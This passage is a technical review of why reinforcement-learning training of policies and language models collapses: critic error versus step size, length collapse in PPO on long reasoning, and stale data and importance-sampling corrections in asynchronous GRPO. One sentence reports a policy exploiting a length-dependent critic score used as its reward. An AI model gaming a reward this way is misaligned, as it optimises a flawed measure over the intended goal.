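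The first average is the critic's predicted gain, and the second is the critic's error, both over the states and actions of the new policy $\pi'$. To replace the second average with the error on the training data, Sandhu and Parr subtract a penalty of $2D/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $D$ is the share of visits that differs between the training data and the new policy. This assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and critic errors of at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The resulting guarantee is no more practical than the TRPO bound. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the penalty is $20{,}000D$, so a shift of 0.5% in the visits gives a penalty of 100, which is the largest possible return.

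The inequality shows that the step-size and critic explanations are closely related. If the new policy chose only actions with a true advantage of zero or more in every state it visited, then by the lemma it could not do worse than the old one, however different the two were. The delivery robot on the bridge failed because its new policy chose to cross carelessly, which had a negative advantage. Large steps are dangerous because the critic, or the policy network itself, is unreliable in states with little data. Limiting the step keeps the policy away from those states. Another option is to collect data there before committing to the change.

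### Holding the target policy fixed

Sandhu and Parr tried the second option. Their method keeps a target policy fixed while a separate behavioural policy collects data and continues to learn. The critic estimates the target policy's returns but trains on states the behavioural policy visits, which are close to those the next target policy will visit. When the critic's estimates have settled, the behavioural policy becomes the new target. In the PPO version, importance ratios between the two policies correct the critic's training targets and the advantages.

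They first compared the new method with standard PPO in Four Rooms, a small grid world where an agent must get from the top-left room to the bottom-right one and its moves often take it in an unintended direction. By about round 50, PPO's critic overestimated the value of squares along the left wall. By round 60, the policy had learned to avoid the bottom-left room, so PPO stopped collecting the data that would have corrected the critic there. Performance collapsed around round 80, and PPO recovered only to a policy that always heads for the upper route, even when chance has pushed the agent towards the lower one. The new method kept its first target policy until round 30, changed it 40 times in 195 rounds and found the optimal policy.

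Successive batches of training states differed by a similar amount under both methods, but the critic's error on the next batch spiked under PPO. The overestimates also came about 30 rounds before the collapse. In this one small task, critic error explains the collapse better than how quickly the visited states changed, and PPO's clip did not prevent the collapse.

Sandhu and Parr then tested two versions on 16 Atari games and 12 control tasks in the Brax simulator. One version changes the target policy at fixed intervals, and the other changes it once the critic's estimates have settled. The table compares both with PPO. The last two columns give the average KL divergence of a policy change as a multiple of PPO's.

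| Tasks | Target policy changes | Median score, % of PPO | Change in target policy | Change in behavioural policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | every 9 rounds | 104.0 | 6.11× | 0.94× |
| Atari | when estimates settle | 105.0 | 1.96× | 0.70× |
| Brax | every 8 rounds | 97.4 | 14.89× | 1.40× |
| Brax | when estimates settle | 100.2 | 1.08× | 1.05× |

In Atari, the version that waits scored significantly better than PPO in six games and significantly worse in none, at a lenient threshold of p = 0.1. Some of the largest gains came in Phoenix and NameThisGame, where Moalla and colleagues had seen PPO collapse. With fixed intervals, scores were 86% higher than PPO's in Phoenix and 84% higher in NameThisGame.

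These results do not show that large steps are safe. The behavioural policy, which collects the data, still uses PPO's clip. With the version that waits, it moved less per round than PPO's policy in most games, so smaller steps might explain part of the gain. They can't explain the gain in NameThisGame, where the behavioural policy moved as far as PPO's or slightly further and still scored much better under both versions.

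The Brax results are less informative. The version that waits changed its target in about 97% of rounds on most tasks, so it was almost the same algorithm as PPO. The version with fixed intervals scored 73% as high as PPO on the two-legged walker and 78% as high on a task in which an arm pushes an object. Sandhu and Parr suspect that the lower scores came from noise in the importance ratios, which vary more for these policies.

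### More critic updates for a plain policy gradient

A plain policy gradient has no step limit, so it provides a more direct test. If it does badly because of its critic, training the critic more should be enough to fix it. In their 2025 paper on value estimation, Wang and colleagues took one gradient step on the policy and between 1 and 100 on the critic for each batch of 2,048 actions. PPO's usual ten passes in minibatches of 64 would give both networks 320 steps. TRPO also trains its critic more than its policy, and four popular software libraries default to between 5 and 80 critic steps per batch.

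The plain policy gradient improved steadily as the number of critic steps rose. With about 50 or more steps, it matched PPO on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah and beat it on Ant and Humanoid. The next table gives final rewards and standard deviations for two values of $\lambda$, with the plain policy gradient taking 100 critic steps per batch.

| Algorithm | λ | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
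| Plain policy gradient | 0.95 | 2602 ± 232 | 3458 ± 647 | 4929 ± 807 |
| PPO | 0.95 | 1965 ± 478 | 2528 ± 507 | 4489 ± 2700 |
| Plain policy gradient | 1 | 2323 ± 436 | 3124 ± 988 | 4381 ± 222 |
| PPO | 1 | 1611 ± 541 | 1432 ± 612 | 2604 ± 1238 |

Wang and colleagues also measured the importance ratios on Hopper. Standard PPO repeatedly exceeded its upper limit of 1.2, as Engstrom and colleagues had found on Humanoid. PPO with a single pass over each batch and the plain policy gradient both stayed within the limit, and so inside the trust region, but earned less reward than standard PPO. Wang and colleagues interpret the clip as giving the critic time to catch up. PPO trains both networks in the same loop, so giving the critic more steps also gives the policy more, but the clip blocks some of the policy's steps while the critic continues to learn.

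They support this with a scaling argument. In a chaotic task, a policy update with learning rate $\beta$ can change the return in proportion to $\beta^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha < 1$ is the Hölder exponent of the landscape. A critic update changes the critic's output only in proportion to the critic's own learning rate. If the two rates are equal, the critic needs a number of steps proportional to $\beta^{\alpha-1}$ to keep up with each policy step. At $\alpha = 0.5$, cutting both rates by a factor of 100 therefore requires ten times as many critic steps per policy step. However, the argument assumes that the return typically changes as fast as the theory allows.

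With one critic step per batch, the plain policy gradient did badly even though its policy steps were small, and more critic steps alone fixed it, so the critic was the bottleneck. This is good evidence against the common belief that plain policy gradients do worse than PPO on these robots because their updates are too large. But the failure was mostly slow or poor learning, and the method takes only one small step on each fresh batch, so the result is little evidence about what happens when steps are large.

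Other results in the same paper favour the step-size explanation. PPO's reward fell after 2 million environment steps on Walker and Ant, while the plain policy gradient kept improving. On Ant and Humanoid, PPO did much better with two passes and minibatches of 512. This change cut gradient steps per batch from 320 to 8 for both the policy and the critic, so it should have made PPO worse if too little critic training had been the problem. Wang and colleagues also say that PPO's default settings update the policy too aggressively on Ant and Humanoid. Larger minibatches also reduce noise, which may account for some of the improvement.

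The PPO baseline was also fairly weak. It did not normalise rewards or advantages or lower the learning rate during training, and Engstrom and colleagues had shown how much such details matter. The measure of critic error is flawed because it compares the critic's predictions with returns from a robot that acts without randomness, so even a perfect critic of the stochastic policy would show some error. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusions to continuous control and make no claim about language models.

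### Length collapse in long reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it receives its only reward, which makes the critic's task much harder. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PPO on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. Soon after training started, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not directly favour short responses.

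Yuan and colleagues traced the problem to the critic's starting weights. Developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, since both turn text into a number. But a reward model learns to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. A critic copied from it therefore undervalues the early part of every response, and its predictions rise as the text gets longer, which makes the newest token appear to have improved the response.

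The size of the error is easy to work out. With $\gamma = 1$ and no reward until the end, the critic's one-step prediction error is $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. If the predicted value rises by 0.01 per token for no good reason, GAE with $\lambda = 0.95$ adds a bias to the advantage of a token that is $n$ tokens from the end:

$$\sum_{l=0}^{n-1} 0.95^l \times 0.01 = 0.2\,\big(1 - 0.95^n\big).$$

This is close to 0.2 for early tokens in a long response and 0.08 for a token ten places from the end, so early tokens get a larger update regardless of their content.

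A small example shows how this can shorten responses. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, as in the experiment. Suppose a full response has 100 tokens and is right 75% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.5. Stopping after 20 tokens and guessing is right half the time, so its expected reward is 0. The critic's prediction rises linearly from −0.5 at the start to 0.5 at the end, so after 20 tokens it is −0.3. Stopping there has an average advantage of 0 − (−0.3) = +0.3, while continuing has only +0.2, by the formula above. The policy therefore learns to stop early, although continuing has an expected reward 0.5 higher.

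With $\lambda = 1$, continuing would get an advantage of 0.5 − (−0.3) = +0.8, and the ranking would be correct. The critic would be just as wrong, but its error would affect both choices equally. More samples at $\lambda = 0.95$ would not correct the ranking, because both numbers are already averages. This kind of collapse therefore comes from an update direction that stays wrong from batch to batch, and it requires neither noise nor an oversized step.

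A second problem is that the critic can't correct its own errors, because its training targets also use $\lambda$. The final reward contributes to the target for a token $n$ places from the end with a weight of $\lambda^n$. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *VAPO* that with $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight at 100 tokens from the end is $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. For tokens further back, the critic learns almost entirely from its own predictions.

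### Critic pretraining and separate values of λ

Yuan and colleagues made two changes to PPO and called the result VC-PPO. Before training the policy, they trained the critic on responses sampled from the frozen policy and the rewards those responses earned, with $\lambda = 1$. During the main training, they kept $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets, so that the reward reached every token at full strength, but used a lower value, such as 0.95, for the policy's advantages to reduce noise.

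They report that AIME accuracy rose from 5.6% to 49.0%, but the first figure comes from a comparison with a context limit of 8,000 tokens and the second from a run with 16,000. At 8,000 tokens for both, accuracy rose from 5.6% to 41.9%, which is still a very large increase. GRPO reached 35.8% at the shorter limit.

| AIME accuracy with an 8,000-token limit | % |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
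| VC-PPO without separate values of λ | 29.4 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

Pretraining the critic stopped the responses from becoming shorter. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop after 100 pretraining steps to overfitting. All these runs used PPO's clip, so a better critic prevented a collapse that the clip's limit on policy steps had not.

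Accuracy also depended on the policy's own $\lambda$. It was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The drop of about 12 points at $\lambda = 1$, where the noise is greatest, suggests that noise also limited performance once the critic was good enough to avoid collapse. The run without separate values also scored 29.4% and matched the $\lambda = 1$ run on two other measures. If both used $\lambda = 1$ throughout, the drop in the table measures this noise rather than reward decay.

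Yuan and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the policy gradient can use any critic without additional bias, but this holds only for the baseline, the prediction subtracted at the current token. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the estimate also contains predictions at later tokens, and errors in those bias it, as in the example of stopping early.

VAPO, from the same laboratory at ByteDance, kept both changes and added five more. The full method scored 60% on AIME 2024, compared with 5% for ordinary PPO. Yue and colleagues then removed one change at a time. Without critic pretraining, the model collapsed as it did under ordinary PPO and reached at most 11%. Without separate values of $\lambda$, it reached 33%. With any other single change removed, it still scored at least 45%.

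One of the added changes makes the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the response length $l$:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}.$$

The formula gives 0.98 for a 1,000-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one. Removing it lowered the score by 15 points. Even with the formula, the final reward has a weight of only about two in a billion at the first token of a 1,000-token response, so early tokens still depend almost completely on the critic. That may be why pretraining the critic made so much difference.

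VAPO also loosened the step limit by raising the upper clip bound from 1.2 to 1.28, so that unlikely tokens could become more common. Restoring the tighter bound of 1.2 lowered the score to 46%. Three runs of the full method reached 60% to 61% without crashing, although later experiments showed that VAPO could collapse too.

### Value estimates within a response

*VinePPO* (2024) found that PPO's critic was barely better than chance at ranking candidate next steps in a mathematical solution. VinePPO replaced the critic with sampling, in which the policy finishes a partly written solution several times and the average reward is used as the value of that point. These estimates are unbiased, but they are noisy and require generating much more text. VinePPO did better than PPO on several mathematical tasks, which shows that poor value estimates hold back learning. The comparison did not examine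 collapse.

Two years later, *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) described the same weakness as "value flattening", in which the critic's predictions miss changes in value within a response. The paper attributes this to training the critic on every token, which penalises predictions that vary, and to neighbouring tokens repeatedly producing nearly the same gradient. Training the critic on a few widely spaced tokens reduced the flattening and improved the policies of two Qwen3 models.

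*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) froze a trained critic and used its score as the only reward for further training. The policy first surpassed ordinary PPO but then lost the gain, because the critic's score depended partly on response length and the policy exploited this. Correcting the score for length and turning it into a yes-or-no reward removed the problem. Because the critic had replaced the reward, this failure is closer to a reward-model failure than to the effect of an inaccurate critic in ordinary PPO.

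### Collapse with fresh data

In VC-PPO and VAPO, the critic's errors biased the policy gradient. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) found that an unstable critic can do harm even when it should introduce no bias. The researchers trained 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models on programming, mathematics and search. They generated each batch with the latest policy and updated the policy once per batch, so the importance ratios were all 1, apart from any numerical differences between the generation and training software, and clipping had no effect. They also set $\lambda = 1$, but PPO still collapsed repeatedly on the programming task.

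With these settings, the critic supplies only a baseline, so its errors add noise but no bias. The collapse supports both the critic explanation and the noise explanation, since the noise came through the critic. Old data can't have caused the collapse, because there was none.

Zhou and colleagues point to the way noise affects the critic's own training. For a given prompt, the average squared gradient of the critic's loss is proportional to

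$$\big(V(s) - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R \mid s),$$

where $R$ is the reward of a sampled response. The first term shrinks as the critic improves, and the second does not. If rewards vary with a standard deviation of 10 points on one programming problem and 40 on another, the second problem contributes 16 times as much noise and can dominate the update. EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. It also splits the critic's batch into four parts and caps the gradient of each one, so that an extreme response affects only a quarter of the batch.

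EasyPPO also leaves responses cut off at the length limit out of the policy's training but keeps them in the critic's. Many programs leave these responses out of training because their rewards are unreliable. If the critic isn't trained on them, it learns the average reward of finished responses only, and the policy loses its incentive to finish. For example, a policy that finishes 90% of its responses with an average reward of 0.5 has an overall average of 0.45 if unfinished responses get zero. A policy that finishes 20% with an average of 0.8 has an overall average of only 0.16, but such a critic would rate it higher. In the programming runs, the share of unfinished responses approached 100% when both networks were trained without them. This is the reverse of the length collapse in VC-PPO, but a critic with the wrong target caused both.

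EasyPPO did not collapse on any of the three tasks, while every other method that Zhou and colleagues tried collapsed on at least one. Those methods included their version of VAPO, which omitted one of VAPO's added losses. They repeated the programming task with three random seeds for EasyPPO and three for PPO with the same treatment of unfinished responses. Two of the PPO runs collapsed, and none of the EasyPPO runs did. The repeated runs are weak evidence by themselves, because if the methods were equally reliable and two of the six runs were bound to collapse, both would be PPO runs one time in five by chance.

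The clearest comparison changed only the weights in the critic's loss. With four critic minibatches per batch, the policy collapsed and did not recover when trained without the weights, but it kept its gains when trained with them. With one minibatch and no weights, the policy's performance dropped but then recovered. The policy's learning rate was the same throughout, so differences in the step limit cannot explain these results. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether a lower policy learning rate would also have prevented the collapse.

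A critic's accuracy needs careful interpretation. In their measurements, one competing method's critic became almost perfect, but only after the policy had collapsed. A collapsed policy may earn much the same reward every time, which makes the reward easy to predict.

### Critic bias and batch size

Because larger batches reduce noise but not critic bias, they offer a way to tell the two apart. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, used this in more than 1,200 runs of PPO and GRPO. They describe each method by two numbers. The alignment $c$ is the cosine similarity between its average gradient and the true one, so bias lowers it. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance relative to the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ trajectories, the expected similarity to the true gradient is approximately

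$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 trajectories, PPO's similarity is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. With 10,000, they are 0.80 and 0.95. The two similarities are equal at 1,500 trajectories, and PPO's cannot exceed 0.8 at any batch size.

The results broadly followed this pattern. On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO overtook PPO at about 1,000 trajectories per batch when PPO relied heavily on its critic, but merely matched PPO when PPO relied on the critic less. On a harder task, which involved long jobs in a computer terminal, GRPO matched PPO at about 2,000 trajectories per batch. On HalfCheetah with 200-step episodes, PPO stayed ahead up to 65,536 trajectories unless it relied heavily on the critic. A biased critic can therefore still help when noise is the larger problem.

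On the control tasks, each update moved the weights by the same distance under both methods, so the differences came from the direction of the updates. The study does not measure collapse, because Wei and colleagues selected the best score or checkpoint from each run, which hides any later fall in performance.

### Collapse without a critic

An inaccurate critic can cause a policy to collapse, but policies also collapse without one. *Unlocking the Critic* notes that many recent reasoning and agent systems are trained without a value network, and collapses still occur with GRPO, which has no critic, especially when its data are old. In the Atari game Phoenix, Moalla and colleagues saw PPO's policy collapse while the critic's features were still varied.

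GRPO also has trouble estimating advantages. It gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a correct step in a failed solution is treated the same as the mistake that ruined it. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that the average reward of eight responses predicted value poorly at points within a response, and that methods with a critic learned more from the same number of samples.

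## Language-model experiments on stale data

In language-model training, much of the data is stale by design. A reasoning model's responses vary greatly in length, and a synchronous program, which finishes a batch of responses before it updates the policy, leaves most of its processors idle while it waits for the longest one. In an asynchronous program, the sampler keeps generating responses with the weights it has while the trainer computes gradients on completed responses and sends the sampler new weights from time to time. The trainer therefore learns from responses that an older version of the policy generated.

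Noukhovitch and colleagues described this arrangement for reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2024, and the AReaL and PipelineRL systems followed in 2025. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these and a similar system made training up to three times as fast. AReaL limits how old the data may get. PipelineRL loads new weights while the sampler is still writing a response, so its beginning and end may come from different versions of the policy. Ordinary GRPO programs also use slightly old data. According to *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026), they commonly make four updates per batch, so the last update uses data that are three updates old.

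Asynchronous training can also isolate the effect of stale data better than the repeated passes over a batch used in robot tasks and Atari games, because the trainer can use each response once and vary only its age.

### Staleness and learning rate

Staleness counts updates, but the usefulness of old data depends on how far the policy has moved. If the sampler's weights are $k$ updates old, the distance is

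$$\theta_t - \theta_{t-k} = \eta \sum_{j=t-k}^{t-1} u_j,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $u_j$ is the optimiser's update before scaling by $\eta$. If 64 updates of equal length all point the same way, the policy moves 64 step lengths. If their directions are random, it typically moves about eight. For small movements, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance.

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied staleness and learning rate together. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using ordinary GRPO without extra correction for stale data. The sampler received new weights every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The table gives the number of updates before collapse, which was the same for both model sizes.

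| Updates between weight copies | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

The product of the interval and the learning rate separates the stable runs from the others. Every run with a product of $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ or less was stable, and every run with $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. Further runs of the larger model at an interval of 32 stayed stable for about 1,400 updates with products up to $2.56 \times 10^{-6}$.

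The two right-hand columns are the best evidence that old data cause collapse. At a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$, the run with an interval of 8 was stable and the run with an interval of 16 collapsed, although nothing else differed. In the two left-hand columns, every run collapsed, and the interval did not affect when it happened. Song and colleagues attribute this to the Adam optimiser, which keeps the step length roughly constant. Once successive updates point the same way, the learning rate alone sets how fast the policy moves, and the policy collapses when it leaves the region around its starting weights where the old data are still a good guide. In all the collapsed Llama runs, the learning rate times the number of updates was $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$.

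However, a learning rate too high even for fresh data would produce the same pattern, and the main sweep had no run with fresh data at every update. The collapse times are also coarse, because Song and colleagues recorded a collapse only when the sampler received new weights. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with an interval of 16 showed a similar relation between learning rate and collapse time, but it tolerated twice as much total movement. At a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, it remained stable for about 800 updates.

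A lower learning rate can also delay the collapse without preventing it. The Llama run with an interval of 32 and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ lasted ten times as long as the run at $10^{-6}$ and still looked stable after 300 updates, but it eventually failed.

Xu and colleagues found in 2026 that successive gradients stay aligned in asynchronous training. Their method, GAC, removes the part of each update along this shared direction. Song and colleagues measured the same alignment as the cosine similarity between each gradient and the one before it. In stable runs, the similarity fell to nearly zero after the first improvement in reward. At the two highest learning rates, it remained elevated for much of the run. This is evidence against noise as the main cause there, because noise alone would make successive gradients point in unrelated directions. Close to the stability boundary, however,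 the similarity first fell to the level of a stable run and rose again only around the collapse. It was therefore of little use as a warning, and the persistent direction could have been either a cause or a result of the collapse.

### Drift and score centering

Old data can push a policy in a consistent direction even when the rewards contain no information at all. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, derive this effect from the formula for the policy gradient. Take one position in a response, and let $p_v$ and $q_v$ be the probabilities that the trainer and the sampler give to the next token $v$. The score $s_v = \nabla_\theta \log p_v$ is the direction of weight change that makes token $v$ more likely. The sampler draws the token, so the expected update is an average under $q$. By the definition of covariance, it splits into two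 parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[A\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[A]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s]}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(A, s)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

The covariance depends on which tokens led to better results. The drift depends on the advantages only through their mean. When $p$ and $q$ are equal, the mean score is zero, because the probabilities sum to 1, and the drift vanishes. When they differ, the mean score is

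$$\mathbb{E}_q[s] = -\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

which is the direction that brings the trainer closer to the sampler. The drift therefore moves the trainer towards the sampler where the mean advantage is positive and away from it where the mean advantage is negative.

Suppose there are only two tokens and one weight, the logit, and the first token has a probability of 0.5 under the trainer and 0.6 under the sampler. The first token's score is +0.5 and the second's is −0.5, so the mean score under the sampler is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. If both tokens earn a reward of 1, neither is better, but the expected update is still 0.1, which moves the trainer's probability toward the sampler's 0.6. If the response already contains a mistake and both tokens have an advantage of −1, the expected update is −0.1. The trainer's probability then falls below 0.5, further from the sampler's,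 which makes the next expected update larger in magnitude.

GRPO subtracts the mean reward of a group of responses, but this does not remove the drift, because the advantages average to zero over the whole group while the drift arises at individual positions. The expected advantage is positive halfway through a response that is on track to reach the right answer, and negative after a mistake.

Whether drift does lasting damage depends on whether the sampler is updated during training. Marek and Ryabinin trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to make a specified number, and slightly altered the sampler's weights. When the sampler then stayed fixed, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. With these rewards, the trainer can only move towards a fixed target, which it eventually reaches. When the sampler received the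 trainer's weights after every step, with the same alteration added each time, rewards of 1 and 0 were the least stable choice. The target now moved with the trainer, so the trainer never reached it.

A stale sampler falls between these two cases. It stays fixed until the next weight copy, so a positive mean advantage pulls the policy back towards its old version and slows learning. A negative mean advantage pushes the policy away from the old version, and the push gets stronger as the gap between the two grows.

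Score centering removes the drift by subtracting the sampler's mean score from the score of every sampled token. In the two-token example, if the first token earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, the correct on-policy update is 0.25. The uncorrected update is 0.30, and centering removes 0.06 of drift, leaving 0.24. An exact importance ratio would give 0.25, but ratios can be very large for rare tokens, so programs truncate them, which brings back some of the drift. An exact critic would also remove the drift, because subtracting the expected reward at each position makes the mean advantage zero. With old data, an accurate baseline therefore corrects a bias as well as reducing noise. Score centering removes the drift without a critic. It needs the sampler's probabilities for the 128 most likely tokens at each position and adds less than 1% to the training time.

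The remaining 0.01 in the example is an error, because centering measures the covariance under the old policy's probabilities. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a related kind of centering from a regression loss and notes that the loss's gradient is not in general an unbiased on-policy gradient either. The error matters more as the data get older. When Marek and Ryabinin updated the sampler of a 0.6-billion-parameter model only every 64 steps, centering worked better with truncated or masked importance weights than alone.

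### The feedback loop

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, followed the remaining error through training. They first separated the effect of old weights from that of numerical differences between the sampler's software and the trainer's. To do so, they ran the trainer's software once more with the sampler's old weights, which gives a third probability, $p_{\text{old}}$, for every token:

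$$\log \frac{p_\theta}{q} = \underbrace{\log \frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}.$$

Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.20, the trainer's software gives it 0.21 with the same weights, and the current policy gives it 0.30. The total ratio of the current policy's probability to the sampler's is 1.5. Lag contributes a factor of 1.43 (0.30/0.21), and the numerical discrepancy between the sampler and the trainer contributes 1.05 (0.21/0.20). In these runs, measured by the logarithms of these factors, the discrepancy from a low-precision sampler stayed at about 0.02 per token, while the lag of a stale sampler grew a hundredfold.

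The lag grows because the policy's own updates create it. Let $D_k$ be the difference between the trainer's and the sampler's weights after $k$ steps. The next step adds the on-policy gradient $g_k$ and the bias due to old data, both multiplied by the learning rate. For small differences the bias is roughly proportional to the difference, so it can be written as $-M D_k$ with a matrix $M$, and

$$D_{k+1} \approx D_k + \eta\,\big(g_k - M D_k\big).$$

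In any direction where $M$ has a negative eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the existing difference by $1 + \eta|\lambda|$. If this factor is 1.1, the difference grows 45-fold in 40 steps. Copying the weights to the sampler resets the difference to zero.

The sign of the advantage determines whether the error grows. Suppose a token is worse than average and the trainer has already halved its probability. In fresh data it would appear half as often and receive half as many downward pushes, but the stale sampler still produces it at the old rate. The trainer therefore pushes it down too hard, which increases the lag and makes the next push even more excessive. If a token is better than average, the stale sampler produces it too rarely, so the upward push is too weak and the error is self-limiting.

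The measurements fit this account. After 20 steps under score centering, the mean lag was −0.66 for tokens with a negative advantage and −0.37 for tokens with a positive one. The two groups had the same lag under importance sampling, which removes this error by weighting each token by its ratio. Li and colleagues also compared how far the weights moved under the two corrections. With a constant bias, the extra movement under centering would be proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps, while a feedback loop would add a squared term. A fit with the squared term explained 98.7% of the variation, against 90% without it. The term's coefficient was also positive in all six combinations of run and learning rate, which is better evidence than the improved fit because an extra term always improves a fit.

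### Accuracy with a frozen sampler

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on Countdown for 40 steps, three times for each correction. Each step used 64 puzzles, with eight responses per puzzle. The stale sampler was scheduled to receive new weights every 64 steps, so it kept the initial weights for the whole run unless a correction refreshed it earlier. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model once per correction. The table gives percentage accuracy on test puzzles at the end of training.

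| Training with a stale sampler | 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.2 | 33.4 | 35.4 |
| Fresh data, for comparison | 46.5 | 57.6 | 55.3 |
| Uncorrected gradient | 0.2 | – | 0.0 |
| Score centering | 12.2 | 15.9 | 51.4 |
| Importance sampling | 20.9 | 0.5 | 51.0 |
| Importance sampling with centering | 32.0 | – | 51.8 |
| Importance sampling with extra weight copies | – | 36.6 | 50.4 |
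| Discrepancy-lag correction | 31.7 | 51.9 | 49.6 |

The on-policy runs used the same learning rate and number of steps as the stale-data runs and improved a great deal, so a single update was not too large for data from the current policy. The same plain gradient destroyed the policy when the data came from the initial weights. The damage therefore depended on how far the policy had moved from the weights that generated the data. The critic explanation does not apply, because none of these methods has a critic.

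Li and colleagues' method, the discrepancy-lag correction, uses centering to counter the numerical discrepancy and a PPO-style clip to counter the lag, with the ratio measured from the sampler's weights. It also copies the trainer's weights to the sampler when the effective sample size falls below half the batch. It had a clear advantage only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. On the smallest model, it did no better than importance sampling with centering, and on the 8-billion-parameter model, centering and all the importance-sampling variants ended within about two percentage points of it.

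Li and colleagues measured each run's KL divergence from an on-policy run and divided it by the divergence between two independent on-policy runs, which they call the noise floor. Ordinary importance sampling failed at step 11, when its effective sample size fell below one half and its divergence rose above the noise floor. By step 30, the divergence was 152 times the floor. The effective sample size was computed from single-token ratios, which vary much less than ratios for whole responses. If the logarithms of the ratios followed a Gaussian distribution, an effective sample size of one half would correspond to a standard deviation of 0.83, at which a typical token is more than twice or less than half as likely as before. A Gaussian with the measured mean would have reached that threshold at step 14. The real ratios had a heavier tail, so a few tokens with very large weights pushed the effective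 sample size below one half earlier.

Much of the improvement on this model came from refreshing the sampler with weight copies. Adding these copies to importance sampling, at the same threshold, raised accuracy from 0.5% to 36.6%, although one of the three runs still collapsed. With the discrepancy-lag correction but no weight copies, accuracy fell below its initial level in two of three runs. A single copy per run, made between steps 20 and 36, kept accuracy above that level in all three.

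The two collapses without weight copies could not be seen in the stale sampler's texts, on which the trainer's KL divergence from the on-policy run stayed at the noise floor. Li and colleagues then had the trainer write its own responses and compared it with the initial policy on them. About 90% of the divergence came from tokens that the initial policy gave a probability below 0.1%, compared with at most 14% before the collapse. The policy had moved to texts that the sampler hardly ever produced, so there were almost no samples for importance ratios to correct. The delivery robot's careless crossing of the bridge is the same kind of failure, since the old policy rarely went there.

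The experiments used small models and short runs, with responses of at most 377 tokens and only 64 test puzzles. The correction also did not save time. A training step on the 1.7-billion-parameter model took 113 seconds with the correction and 50 seconds with fresh data, partly because the program did a redundant calculation. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how stale data harm training than of which correction to use in a large run.

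### Tying the learning rate to effective sample size

Huang and colleagues saw a similar sequence with a different kind of importance weight. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems, using responses up to ten updates old. Each response had a single weight, the product of its token ratios, truncated at 8. The effective sample size fell first, then the KL divergence between sampler and trainer rose sharply, and reward and accuracy dropped. Synchronous runs with the same settings trained normally.

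Their remedy is variance controlled policy optimization (VCPO). It treats a batch with a small effective sample size as a small batch, and small batches call for a lower learning rate. A common rule for Adam sets the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, so VCPO uses

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho_{\text{off}}}{\rho_{\text{on}}}},$$

where $\rho_{\text{off}}$ is the effective sample size as a fraction of the current batch and $\rho_{\text{on}}$ is the same fraction in an on-policy batch. If it falls from 90% to 10%, the learning rate drops to a third.

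VCPO also replaces the group's mean reward with a baseline chosen to minimise the variance of the weighted gradient:

$$b = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\, \|g_i\|^2 R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\, \|g_i\|^2}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the importance weight of response $i$, $g_i$ is the gradient of its log-probability, and $R_i$ is its reward. The responses that would change the model's parameters most therefore count most in the baseline. Both parts improved stability when Huang and colleagues tested them separately, and the combination worked best.

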